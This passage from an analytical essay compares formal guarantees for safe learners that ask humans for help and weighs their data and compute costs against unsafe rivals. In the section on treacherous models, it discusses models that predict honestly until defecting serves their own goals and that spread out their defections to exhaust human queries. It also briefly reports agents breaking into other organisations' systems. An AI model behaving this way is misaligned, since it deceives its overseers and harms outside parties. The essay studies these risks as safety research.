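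$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3 \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so queries must become rarer, but the limit is enormous. Suppose there are two actions and the true model has a prior of 1%. To keep it among the top models with 99% probability, we need α = 0.0001, which makes the right-hand side about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. The imitator could ask for help at every one of the first four quadrillion steps without violating the theorem. If α is a fixed fraction of *w*, the limit grows as 1/*w*⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this disappointing and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

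In their small experiment, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations stopped fitting their tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the human agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator averaged 487 queries per run. That is about 4% of its recommendations, because most steps involved no request from a client. If the models started out equally likely, the theorem's limit for this problem is about 10⁵⁰.

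The guarantee about dangerous events has a similar weakness. The probability of an action can at most double at each step, but these factors can multiply over a long run. By the theorem, an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. But with the figures above and a run of 1,000 steps, the theorem gives a limit below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than seven million zeros after the decimal point. In practice, the guarantee covers things that the demonstrator would never do. It also requires the world to react to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

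### How many queries a treacherous model can force

Cohen presented the work in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a defence against treacherous models, which predict well until a wrong prediction would serve their own goals. If the true model is still among the top models at that moment, its prediction differs from the treacherous model's, and the imitator asks for help.

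One commenter showed that the imitator could kill the demonstrator if α is too large. Suppose 10 billion models are equally likely, and all except the true one have the imitator kill her at the same moment. With α = 1/10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, almost certainly not including the true one, and it kills her. Later queries get no reply, so the imitator eventually concludes that she always meant to do nothing. With α below one in 10 billion, the imitator keeps every model and asks for help in time. Cohen agreed that α has to be small enough.

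Paul Christiano asked how many queries that would take. He imagined *N* hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them correct, and *N* decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, all but one of the bad hypotheses imply the right action, and the remaining one implies that this action would be catastrophic. So one hypothesis always conflicts with the rest, and it is wrong at every decision except the unknown one, where it is correct. The learner therefore has to ask every time, as it does with the parcels. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the number of queries is 1 divided by the prior probability of the correct hypothesis.

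A realistic model of a person would have a tiny prior. If the model took a trillion bits to write down, and each extra bit halved the prior, the number of queries would have about 300 billion digits.

Cohen thought the case unrealistic, at least early on. Almost any observation, such as a paragraph of text, would rule out at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true one, so the number of queries would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. The problem would arise later, when the remaining models all predicted well and differed only in when they would defect. Christiano replied that a theorem should cover this later stage, since the system's safety would depend on it.

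The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that does cover it, for a deterministic demonstrator with two possible actions, 0 and 1. She assumed that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, that all malign hypotheses together have a prior of at most ε, and that a predictor using only benign hypotheses is safe. At each step, let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the total priors of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1:

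- If *p*₀ > *p*₁ + ε, or no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, choose 0.
- If *p*₁ > *p*₀ + ε, or no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, choose 1.
- Otherwise, make a query.

A lead of more than ε is safe because the same action would still win if all the malign hypotheses were removed. The benign majority may be wrong, but by assumption its mistakes are harmless. The algorithm therefore asks for help almost only where the rival would err *dangerously*, and it doesn't try to prevent ordinary mistakes.

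Its queries come in two stages. While the surviving hypotheses have a total prior well above ε, a query happens only if they are split almost evenly, so each answer eliminates about half of the total. That takes about log(1/ε) queries. Once the total is down to about ε, each query might eliminate only one hypothesis, but each has a prior of at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ of them left. The total is roughly

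$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

In one favourable case, ε is one in a million and δ is one in 100 million. The first term is then about 20 (using base-2 logarithms) and the second is 100, so about 120 queries are enough. A rate of 1/δ would have meant 100 million queries. Christiano accepted the argument, but expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², or 10,000 here, for a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random.

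He also thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. That would mean about 10³⁰ queries, which would take all eight billion people on Earth five trillion years to answer at one per second each. If the models are a trillion bits long, a treacherous one needs to be only 100 bits shorter than the honest one to produce this ratio. Christiano thought it would be surprising if the two lengths were closer than that.

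Cohen's best guess was that an honest model is shorter than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to defect, so it contains an honest model. Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. People are compressible, so the shortest description of a person might well have this form. He added that if Cohen were right, developers could just use the simplest model and wouldn't need any of this machinery. Cohen agreed, and said he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

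Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether many treacherous models would require many queries. One query can eliminate every model that defects at that moment, so the models would have to spread out their defections to require more queries than the human will answer. Cohen argued that no model would have a reason to do so, since an early defector is eliminated and only the others benefit. Christiano thought competent models would still manage to spread out. If there were a billion of them and developers could make a billion queries, some model should be able to do at least as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity allowed.

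I find Christiano's doubt about the ratio more worrying than the dispute over timing, because nobody in the exchange had a way to measure ε or δ. Kosoy suggested designing a better prior, but Christiano feared that any flaw in it would give a treacherous model something to exploit.

Other commenters objected that developers do not train AI systems this way. Gradient descent usually produces one network, not a ranked list of hypotheses. Developers could train several networks and have the system ask for help when they disagree, but networks trained in similar ways may make the same mistake, and then the system would not ask. Cohen replied that he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. If two language models each had a 10% error rate and their errors were as correlated as in Chen's tests, they would share about half their mistakes, and a learner that asks only when they disagree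 could fail to ask for help on that half.

### Doing better than the adviser

An imitator can at best match the person it imitates. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already described a learner that can do better than its human adviser and still avoid traps.

At each step the learner either acts itself or delegates to the adviser and watches what she does. The adviser must never take an action that loses value in the long run, and in every situation she must have at least some fixed probability of taking the best action. If every action is safe, an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions, so a learner that always delegates can do very badly.

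The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each about both the world and the adviser. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks the other surviving hypotheses and delegates if, under at least one of them, the adviser would never take that action. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, since otherwise it could never stop delegating.

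Asking for help solves the problem of the warehouse robot and the two ramps. Suppose the robot has a supervisor who never uses the new ramp if it leads to the pit, and uses it one time in ten if it is a shortcut. The robot delegates to her until it sees her use the new ramp, and gives up after 100 attempts. In the good world, it loses about 4.5 points on average while waiting for her to choose the shortcut. There is also a 0.003% chance that she never chooses it in those attempts. The robot would then lose half a million points over a million rounds, which adds about 13 points to its average loss. In the bad world it loses nothing. Its average loss is therefore at most about 18 points in either world, whereas any learner without help loses at least 250,000 points in one of them.

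In general, Kosoy's bound on lost reward grows as the horizon to the power ¾, and the number of delegations grows roughly as the horizon to the power ¼. Ignoring constants, that is 32,000 points of lost reward and 32 delegations over a million rounds. But the bound on lost reward also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with only 100 hypotheses, the horizon has to exceed a trillion rounds before the bound is lower than the largest possible loss. The proof also assumes finitely many situations and actions.

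### Multiplying the chances of survival

If a mistake might be the last one, adding up errors is misleading. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and they multiply the payoffs. Even a payoff of 0.999 in every round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. If *x*ₜ is the situation in round *t*, *y*ₜ the learner's action, *m*(*x*ₜ) the mentor's and μₜ the payoff, regret is the difference between the two chances of survival:

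$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The learner never sees these payoffs, because in real life we see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It can learn only from what the mentor does. It also needs to apply the mentor's answers to new situations, so Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

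This assumption isn't enough. They prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the learner is almost certain not to survive where the mentor certainly would.

Here is a numerical version of their construction with *L* = 1. Situations are random numbers between 0 and 1. The range is divided into 10,000 sections, and a separate coin flip for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe that averages one in 40,000 and reaches its maximum, one in 20,000, at the centre of a section. A learner with a million rounds and 1,000 queries can ask about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. The expected number of catastrophes is 450,000/40,000 ≈ 11, and the learner's chance of avoiding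 them all is about one in 77,000, even though no single mistake adds a risk of more than one in 20,000.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the most mistakes the best possible learner can be forced to make. Another is that the class has a finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of its flexibility, and that there is a limit on how heavily an opponent can concentrate on a few hard cases.

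The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by giving weights to the candidate policies and adjusting them using queries made at random times. It limits the danger of each mistake by also querying the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has already shown it the action it is about to take. If one number describes each situation, then, up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes and 100,000 queries over a million rounds. Each mistake adds a risk of about one in 10,000, for a total of 1%.

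As the run gets longer, both the total added risk and the share of rounds with a query approach zero. This holds for any number of dimensions *n*, but the rates become very poor:

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{queries} \sim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

With ten numbers per situation instead of one, the algorithm makes queries in 72% of a million rounds, and the added risk is 52%. Reducing the query rate to 1% would take 10⁸⁴ rounds.

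This result also requires local generalization. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even when the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are well spread out.

### Earning reward as well

A robot that can stay switched off can easily avoid catastrophe. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether a learner could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) showed that it can.

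The learner and the mentor start in the same place, each lives with the results of its own actions, and their total rewards are compared. A learner that falls into the pit therefore gets no credit for doing as well as possible from inside it. Avoiding catastrophe also limits how much reward the learner loses. If its actions add a total probability *q* of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would, it loses at most about *q* points per round, or *qT* over the run. The earlier guarantee makes *q* shrink to zero as *T* grows, so the average loss per round does too.

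Up to constants and logarithmic factors, both the lost reward and the number of queries grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). For a million rounds, that comes to 3% of the rounds in one dimension and 53% in ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which no current method provides. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help considerably, because the learner would no longer have to ask for help across the whole space of situations.

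Unlike Kosoy's, their result allows infinitely many situations. The tradeoff is that it only guarantees that the learner will do about as well as its mentor.

### Which standard each guarantee meets

| Learner | Source | Compared with | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, may ask | Li and colleagues | any rival | curve parity, if a query does not count as an error |
| At most *k* mistakes, may ask | Sayedi and colleagues | any rival | cumulative parity with an allowance of *k*, on the same condition |
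| Imitator | Cohen and colleagues | demonstrator | final error parity, in the limit |
| Delegating learner | Kosoy | best policy | cumulative parity, with an allowance that shrinks as a share of the run |
| Catastrophe avoider | Plaut and colleagues (2024) | mentor | cumulative parity for catastrophes only |
| Reward earner | Plaut and colleagues (2025) | mentor | cumulative parity, with an allowance that shrinks as a share of the run |

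The last four guarantees do not mention the unsafe rival. Kosoy's still covers it, because no rival can earn more on average than the best policy. The guarantees about mentors and demonstrators cover the rival only if the human is at least as good as the rival. One reader of Cohen's post objected that a safe imitator of a human will not be competitive if some other method produces superhuman systems. Cohen answered by proposing iterated amplification, in which each system helps a human to train its successor. He thought the bounds would carry over from one round to the next, but would grow.

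None of these learners matches the rival's individual mistakes. The imitator comes closest, but it learns to reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes.

In the first row, whether the safe learner matches the unsafe learner's whole learning curve depends entirely on how we count requests for help. The safe learner isn't allowed to make mistakes, so it makes none from the first round on, but it might need help in 1,023 rounds. An unsafe learner that guesses never has to wait for human reviewers.

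### When waiting is dangerous

All these theorems assume that the mentor acts in the same round as the query and that nothing bad happens in between. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy made this an explicit assumption of her algorithm and wrote that it "can and should be questioned". A car travelling at 30 metres per second, for example, covers 60 metres in the two seconds a remote operator might take to reply.

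Suppose that each wait for help carries a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe. A learner that makes 1,023 queries then has a 1% chance of a catastrophe while it waits. The catastrophe avoider with one-dimensional situations makes about 100,000 queries in a million rounds, which gives it a 63% chance. In longer runs its chance approaches 100%, because the number of queries keeps growing even as their rate falls towards zero.

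If waiting is dangerous, a safe learner needs a limit on its total number of queries. The learner that may never be wrong has one, and so does Kosoy's algorithm from the 2021 debate if ε/δ is small. The imitator's theorem does not provide one, because it limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities. If the imitator asked with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, that sum would be only about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit.

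A learner can sometimes avoid the wait by taking a default action that is safe while it lasts, such as pulling over. It could also ask earlier. Cohen and colleagues mention experiments in which an imitator can ask at any time what the demonstrator would do in any of a fixed set of situations, even ones it hasn't reached yet. But somebody has to foresee those situations, and a cautious learner asks mostly about unforeseen ones.

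Christiano also raised the possibility that all the aligned systems might stop and wait at the same moment. Systems with similar training would find the same events confusing. If they shared reviewers, they would have to queue for answers while the unsafe systems kept working.

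## How much more data a safe learner can afford to need

A learner that avoids untested options or waits for help usually takes longer to become good at its task. A learner's sample complexity is the number of cases it needs to reach a given error rate with high probability. Suppose the unsafe learner reaches a 5% error rate after 1,000 cases and the safe learner needs 3,000. Whether developers can accept this delay depends on how the gap changes as both systems keep learning.

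### A fixed delay or a constant multiple

The safe learner might always need 2,000 more cases than the unsafe learner to reach the same error rate, or it might always need three times as many. To match the unsafe learner's error rate after a million cases, it would need 1,002,000 cases under the fixed delay and three million under the constant multiple.

A learner with a fixed delay of *L* does as well after *n* cases as the rival did after *n* − *L*. With a constant multiple of *r*, it does as well as the rival did after *n*/*r*. Suppose the rival's error rate is proportional to *n*⁻ᵅ, a power law with no floor. Dividing the safe learner's error rate by the rival's gives

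$$\text{fixed delay: } \left(1-\frac{L}{n}\right)^{-\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{constant multiple: } r^{\alpha}$$

A fixed delay fades. With *L* = 10,000 and α = 0.5, the safe learner's error rate is 41% higher than the rival's after 20,000 cases but only 0.5% higher after a million. The expression for a constant multiple does not contain *n*, so the safe learner's error rate stays higher by the same proportion for ever:

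| Exponent α | Error if *r* = 2 | Error if *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% higher | 26% higher |
| 0.24 | 18% higher | 74% higher |
| 1/3 | 26% higher | 2.2 times as high |
| 0.5 | 41% higher | 3.2 times as high |

The difference between a fixed delay and a constant multiple is even larger under cumulative parity. A fixed delay adds at most *L* errors in total, because the safe learner follows the rival's curve after the delay, so an allowance of *L* is always enough. (The effect of a limit on requests for help fades in the same way if the limit does not grow with the run.) If the safe learner instead needs a constant multiple of the rival's data, its extra errors eventually exceed any fixed allowance when α is below 1. For example, if the rival's error rate is *n* to the power −0.5, it makes about 2,000 errors in a million cases, and a learner that needs ten times the data makes about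 6,300. The difference of 4,300 grows to 43,000 after 100 million cases.

A fixed delay fits Christiano's hope that the share of resources spent on safety would shrink towards zero. A learner that always needs twice the data does not fit it, because it uses half of its data to catch up, however large the run.

### Measured exponents

The exponents for large language models are fairly small, so a safe learner that needs a constant multiple of the data would seem to have only slightly higher loss when given the same amount. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and researchers usually plot it against data or compute (the amount of calculation in training). Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute. For data, the original study of the Chinchilla models reported 0.28, and a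 later re-analysis found 0.37. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found 0.23 to 0.24 in smaller experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating any such law as a local empirical model, since different conditions can give different exponents.

Real curves also have a floor, and *r*ᵅ applies only to the loss above it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimate a floor of about 1.9 and a loss of 3.17 for their best recipe on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). With that many tokens, a learner that needed twice the data would have 18% more loss above the floor but only about 7% more total loss.

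However, the smaller the exponent, the more data a learner needs to make up a deficit. A learner whose loss above the floor is 10% too high needs about 1.5 times as much data to catch up at α = 0.24, and 2.6 times as much at α = 0.1.

To measure a multiple in practice, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits a power law to one reference method and calculates how much data that method would need to match each of the others. Kim, Kotha and colleagues point out that two methods with the same exponent and the same floor differ by a constant multiple at every scale. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the coefficients in front of their power laws, the multiple is

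$$r = \left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Liu and Gore think that changes to a model's architecture or data alter the coefficients of its scaling law but not the exponents. If the same is true of safety methods, a safe learner will need a constant multiple of the data an unsafe learner needs to reach the same error. But this is a position paper, and Liu and Gore acknowledge the mainstream view that the exponents depend on the data.

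A multiple that grows with scale would be worse than a fixed one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, discusses an experiment that compared a modern Transformer, the standard design for language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one with 30 times the compute. A safe design that could not use such a technique would fall further behind as its developers used more compute.

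### When training never finishes

Final error parity assumes that both learners finish learning, but when error follows a power law, it keeps falling as the learner gets more data. Developers stop when they run out of money, data or time, so the "final" error rate depends on their budget. Suppose a safe learner always needs ten times as much data as its rival to reach the same error rate. It fails final error parity if its developers have the same budget as the rival's and passes if they have ten times as much, so the standard becomes a claim about efficiency.

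A reader of alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI raised a similar difficulty. Hubinger had asked separately whether each proposal was competitive in training and in performance. The reader doubted that the two were different, because more training always seemed to improve performance. If so, any handicap would just make training less efficient.

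One person replied that most training set-ups eventually stop improving, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and then need better algorithms. Another agreed about individual models but not about families of similar models, since GPT-3 presumably got better results than GPT-2 partly because more was spent on training it. Somebody also suggested that training is a one-time expense, while the losses from poor performance recur. The first person answered that the distinction between training and performance still wouldn't hold, because if enough training could always fix poor performance, "not good enough" would just mean "not trained for long enough".

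Experiments on reinforcement learning since then suggest that the flatline is real for a single model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on training a language model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They describe the share of problems it solves after an amount of compute *C* as

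$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*₀ is the starting level, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute that produces half of the gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. A safety method that doubled *C*_mid and changed nothing else would exactly double the compute needed to reach any given level.

On this curve, though, even a constant multiple eventually makes little difference to the share of problems solved. Suppose *R*₀ = 0, *A* = 0.61 and *B* = 1, and the safe learner needs twice as much compute as its rival to reach the same score. When the rival solves 30.5% of the problems, the safe learner solves 20% with the same compute. With 100 times as much compute each, the rival solves 60.4% and the safe learner 59.8%.

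More training could not make up for a safety method that lowered the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling, *A*, from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision. A safe design with a ceiling of 0.52 could never solve 55% of the problems. They also found that methods that look better with little compute can end up worse with a lot, so developers may misjudge a safe design from a short trial.

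These ceilings apply to a fixed model and fixed training data, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, increased model size along with compute in two simulated games. They gave each agent an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it outscored other agents on the same levels. The best rating rose by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute. In the first game, an agent that needed ten times a rival's compute to reach the same rating would always be about 241 points behind at equal compute, and would lose about 80% of their comparisons. An agent that needed twice the compute would lose about 60%.

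Both agents finished their largest runs about 80 points below the predicted rating, which may be an early sign of flattening. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both an S-shaped law and a straight-line law as local approximations within one theoretical model of training, so a curve that looks straight so far could still level off.

So the reply is right about any one model, but the reader's doubt is justified for developers who can keep moving to larger models. Some tasks also leave little room for any model to improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A safe learner can need far more data than its rival on such a task and still match it for practical purposes.

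### From extra data to lost months

Developers' resources grow from year to year, which turns a constant multiple into a fixed delay on the calendar. Suppose training resources grow *g*-fold a year for everybody. A safe system that needs *r* times the resources performs today as the rival did when its developers had 1/*r* of today's budget. That was

$$\frac{\ln r}{\ln g} \ \text{years ago}$$

Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell nearly fourfold each year, so a classifier that needed ten times the resources would have reached the same accuracy for the same money about 21 months later.

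Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Better software and data also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is a tenfold reduction per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the growth in training compute by this reduction gives the growth in "effective compute", which is 50-fold a year on these figures. Text on the web grows only about 3% a year, according to the figures Kim, Kotha and colleagues use.

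| Resource | Growth per year | Delay if *r* = 2 | Delay if *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 50-fold | 2 months | 7 months |
| Training compute alone | 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months |
| Chip performance on a fixed budget | 1.49-fold | 21 months | 5.8 years |
| Web text | 1.03-fold | 23 years | 78 years |

The top row is very uncertain. The delay for a tenfold multiple ranges from 5 to 12 months over the essay's interval for software progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates only a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, based on the falling price of running open models, which would make the delay about 10 months. The row also assumes that a safe design benefits from every software improvement, which it may not if some are unsafe.

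Growth in a company's own spending gives another estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, needing twice as much compute would set Anthropic back six months and OpenAI nearly eight.

Developers can't easily accommodate the extra data by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic. If the rival trains for three months, a safe system that needs ten times as much data would take 30 months on the same chips, so its developers would have to buy or rent more chips.

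Faster growth shortens the delay but does not close the performance gap on any given day. With a compute exponent of 1/6 and *r* = 10, the safe system's loss above the floor is 47% higher than the rival's, whether the delay is seven months or seven years. The delay is useful for predicting when a safe system will be able to do a certain job, but a customer choosing between two products today will notice the gap.

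### Cheap data and scarce judgement

A simulator can produce almost any amount of data. Zheng and colleagues, who were not trying to save data, used 135 billion frames of play for their largest run in the game Craftax and scored 54.0%. The previous best published result was 20.6%, with 4 billion frames. If a safe learner needs 34 times as many simulated frames, its developers mainly need more computers.

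Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimate that developers could get the same results from about a fifth of the text by using stronger regularisation (a way to stop a model from memorising its data), using larger models and averaging many models. This would offset a safe learner's need for five times as much text, but only if the unsafe learner's developers did not use the same methods.

Many safety methods depend on human judgement, which is harder to scale up. One rough indicator of how fast its supply is growing is the revenue of Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to assess AI systems' answers. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% in a year. About two thirds goes to the experts. If the supply of expert judgement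 grew at that rate, a safe learner that needed ten times as much of it would be delayed by 4.3 years. The supply may well be growing more slowly, because revenue also rises when prices rise or when a company takes business from competitors.

The amount of judgement a safety method needs is what matters in practice, and for some purposes it is very small. BeaverTails, a public collection, contains 334,000 question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels, according to *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026). But *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) made models comparably safe using only 700 examples selected from a set of about 40,000. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten examples taught three models to refuse harmful requests about as well as 1,000 did, though the resulting safety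 was cruder because the models trained on ten also refused many harmless requests.

The quality of the labels can matter more than their number. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) trained two small Google models to recognise unsafe advertisements, using either about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers or 250 to 450 labels from experts on the most confusing cases. They measured how far each model agreed with experts beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. With the expert labels, the larger model's score rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The smaller model did about equally well with either set.

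All the models levelled off well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was about 0.8. For these models, labelling more cases in the same way would probably not have closed the gap.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested a method for RLHF based on people's choices between pairs of answers. The method updates the model continually and asks about the pairs whose comparison is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that had 200,000. They project that one million choices would match a billion, a thousandfold reduction. On that projection, the number of choices the standard method needs grows slightly faster than the square of the number the new one needs, so the ratio between them keeps growing.

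The thousandfold figure extrapolates far beyond the experiment, which had 200,000 training prompts. The experiment also simulated human raters with a reward model, which was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger AI system, and trained on real human choices. Real raters might be less consistent, and Asghari and colleagues expect answers to become too complex for people to compare.

The new method also has to collect its feedback in stages, because it updates the model after every batch of 64 choices. Collecting 20,000 choices therefore takes about 313 rounds. The standard method can collect all 200,000 of its choices at once, because every answer comes from the original model. If human raters needed an hour for each round, the 313 rounds would take 13 days, and if they needed a day, ten months.

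## Which standard the argument from competitive pressure requires

Waiting ten months for human feedback would ruin some developers and barely affect others, depending on how they compete. The argument that safe AI has to be competitive has four premises:

1. Developers can build an unsafe rival to any safe design.
2. People choose between the safe design and the rival by how well each performs.
3. If the safe design performs much worse, people will abandon it.
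4. If enough people abandon safe designs, the result will be a disaster.

Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, drew a demanding conclusion from this kind of reasoning in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*. He said that without widespread international regulation, researchers should develop safety techniques so good that everyone would want to use them. His example was RLHF, because no law requires it but developers would be at a disadvantage without it.

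Even if people choose by performance, they may measure it at different times. A buyer of a finished product never sees the mistakes it made in training, whereas someone whose system is still learning on the job sees all of them. A government that wants to be first with a new weapon may care only about how soon it is ready. The same safe learner could therefore be good enough for one of them but not for the other two.

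### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three meanings of "competitive". A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs about as little to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can create it about as soon. Kokotajlo searched an alignment researchers' forum and found that "competitive" usually referred to performance, sometimes to cost, and sometimes to both.

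*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A training method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

In the discussion of *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Hubinger said training competitiveness roughly combines cost and date. Kokotajlo replied that this doesn't work if a system is expensive to run, because his "cost" includes running it. Another commenter thought developers could sustain a high building cost more easily than a high running cost. For example, a system that still needs human approval long after deployment would have a high running cost.

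Christiano said he usually treats performance and cost as a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", because developers can usually trade one for the other. He aimed for an overhead of about 10% with iterated amplification. Kokotajlo objected that the exchange rate depends on the situation. In an ordinary economy, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a political conflict that the cleverest strategist will win, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth.

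None of these definitions covers mistakes made while learning. Such mistakes still matter if someone has to pay for the damage, if they delay the finished system, or if customers see them. Four kinds of competition differ in which of these conditions hold.

### A race to a threshold

Kokotajlo imagines an AI system that starts to improve extremely fast once it reaches a certain level of performance, which gives its owners a decisive advantage over everybody else. A competing project that needed another 100 days would lose, even if its system would be twice as capable and half the price.

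Let ε be the error rate at the threshold, and let τₛ(ε) and τᵤ(ε) be the number of days that the safe learner and the rival need to reach it. If the safe team starts *L* days earlier, it wins when

$$\tau_s(\varepsilon) < \tau_u(\varepsilon) + L$$

Only the point where each learning curve reaches the threshold matters. In the earlier example with a million decisions, the rival reached an error rate of 1% after 10,000 decisions and learner A after 100,000. If the threshold is 1% and both learners work at the same speed, A loses the race even though it has final error parity. Learner D ties with the rival because it reaches 1% at the same moment, even though it was erring 15% of the time just before. Learner B errs 1.09% of the time from start to finish, so it never reaches 1%, but it would win immediately if the threshold were 2%.

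For the argument from competitive pressure, early errors matter only if they cause delays, as they did when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. A safe learner can also be delayed without making any errors, by waiting for answers to its queries. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, a safe learner that needs 2.9 times as much as an unsafe one would be about 100 days late, so its developers would need at least that much of a lead.

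Kokotajlo later doubted his definition of date-competitive. A rival that developers *can* build first is dangerous only if they do build it. If there were only a few major projects and all of them were fairly responsible, the design that could be built soonest would be more likely to be built first, but developers might still build a safer one before it.

### Products that developers train in private

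Many companies train a system privately and sell the finished version. Their customers compare the error rates and prices of the products on sale. To compete, a safe system therefore has to match the unsafe learner's final error rate by the day it goes on sale, at a similar running cost. Its earlier mistakes matter to customers only if they raised the price or delayed the release.

An alignment tax is whatever developers give up to make a system safe. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, measures lost performance, such as a higher error rate, by how much extra computation the safe system needs on each task to do as well as the unsafe one. If the safe system has to attempt every task twice and keep the better result, the tax is 100%.

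If a product sells well, an extra running cost soon exceeds an extra development cost. Suppose an unsafe system costs one cent per request to run. One safe version adds $200 million to the development cost, another adds 10% to the cost of each request, and neither adds any other cost. The two extra costs are equal after 200 billion requests. After two trillion, the second version's extra cost is $2 billion, ten times the first's.

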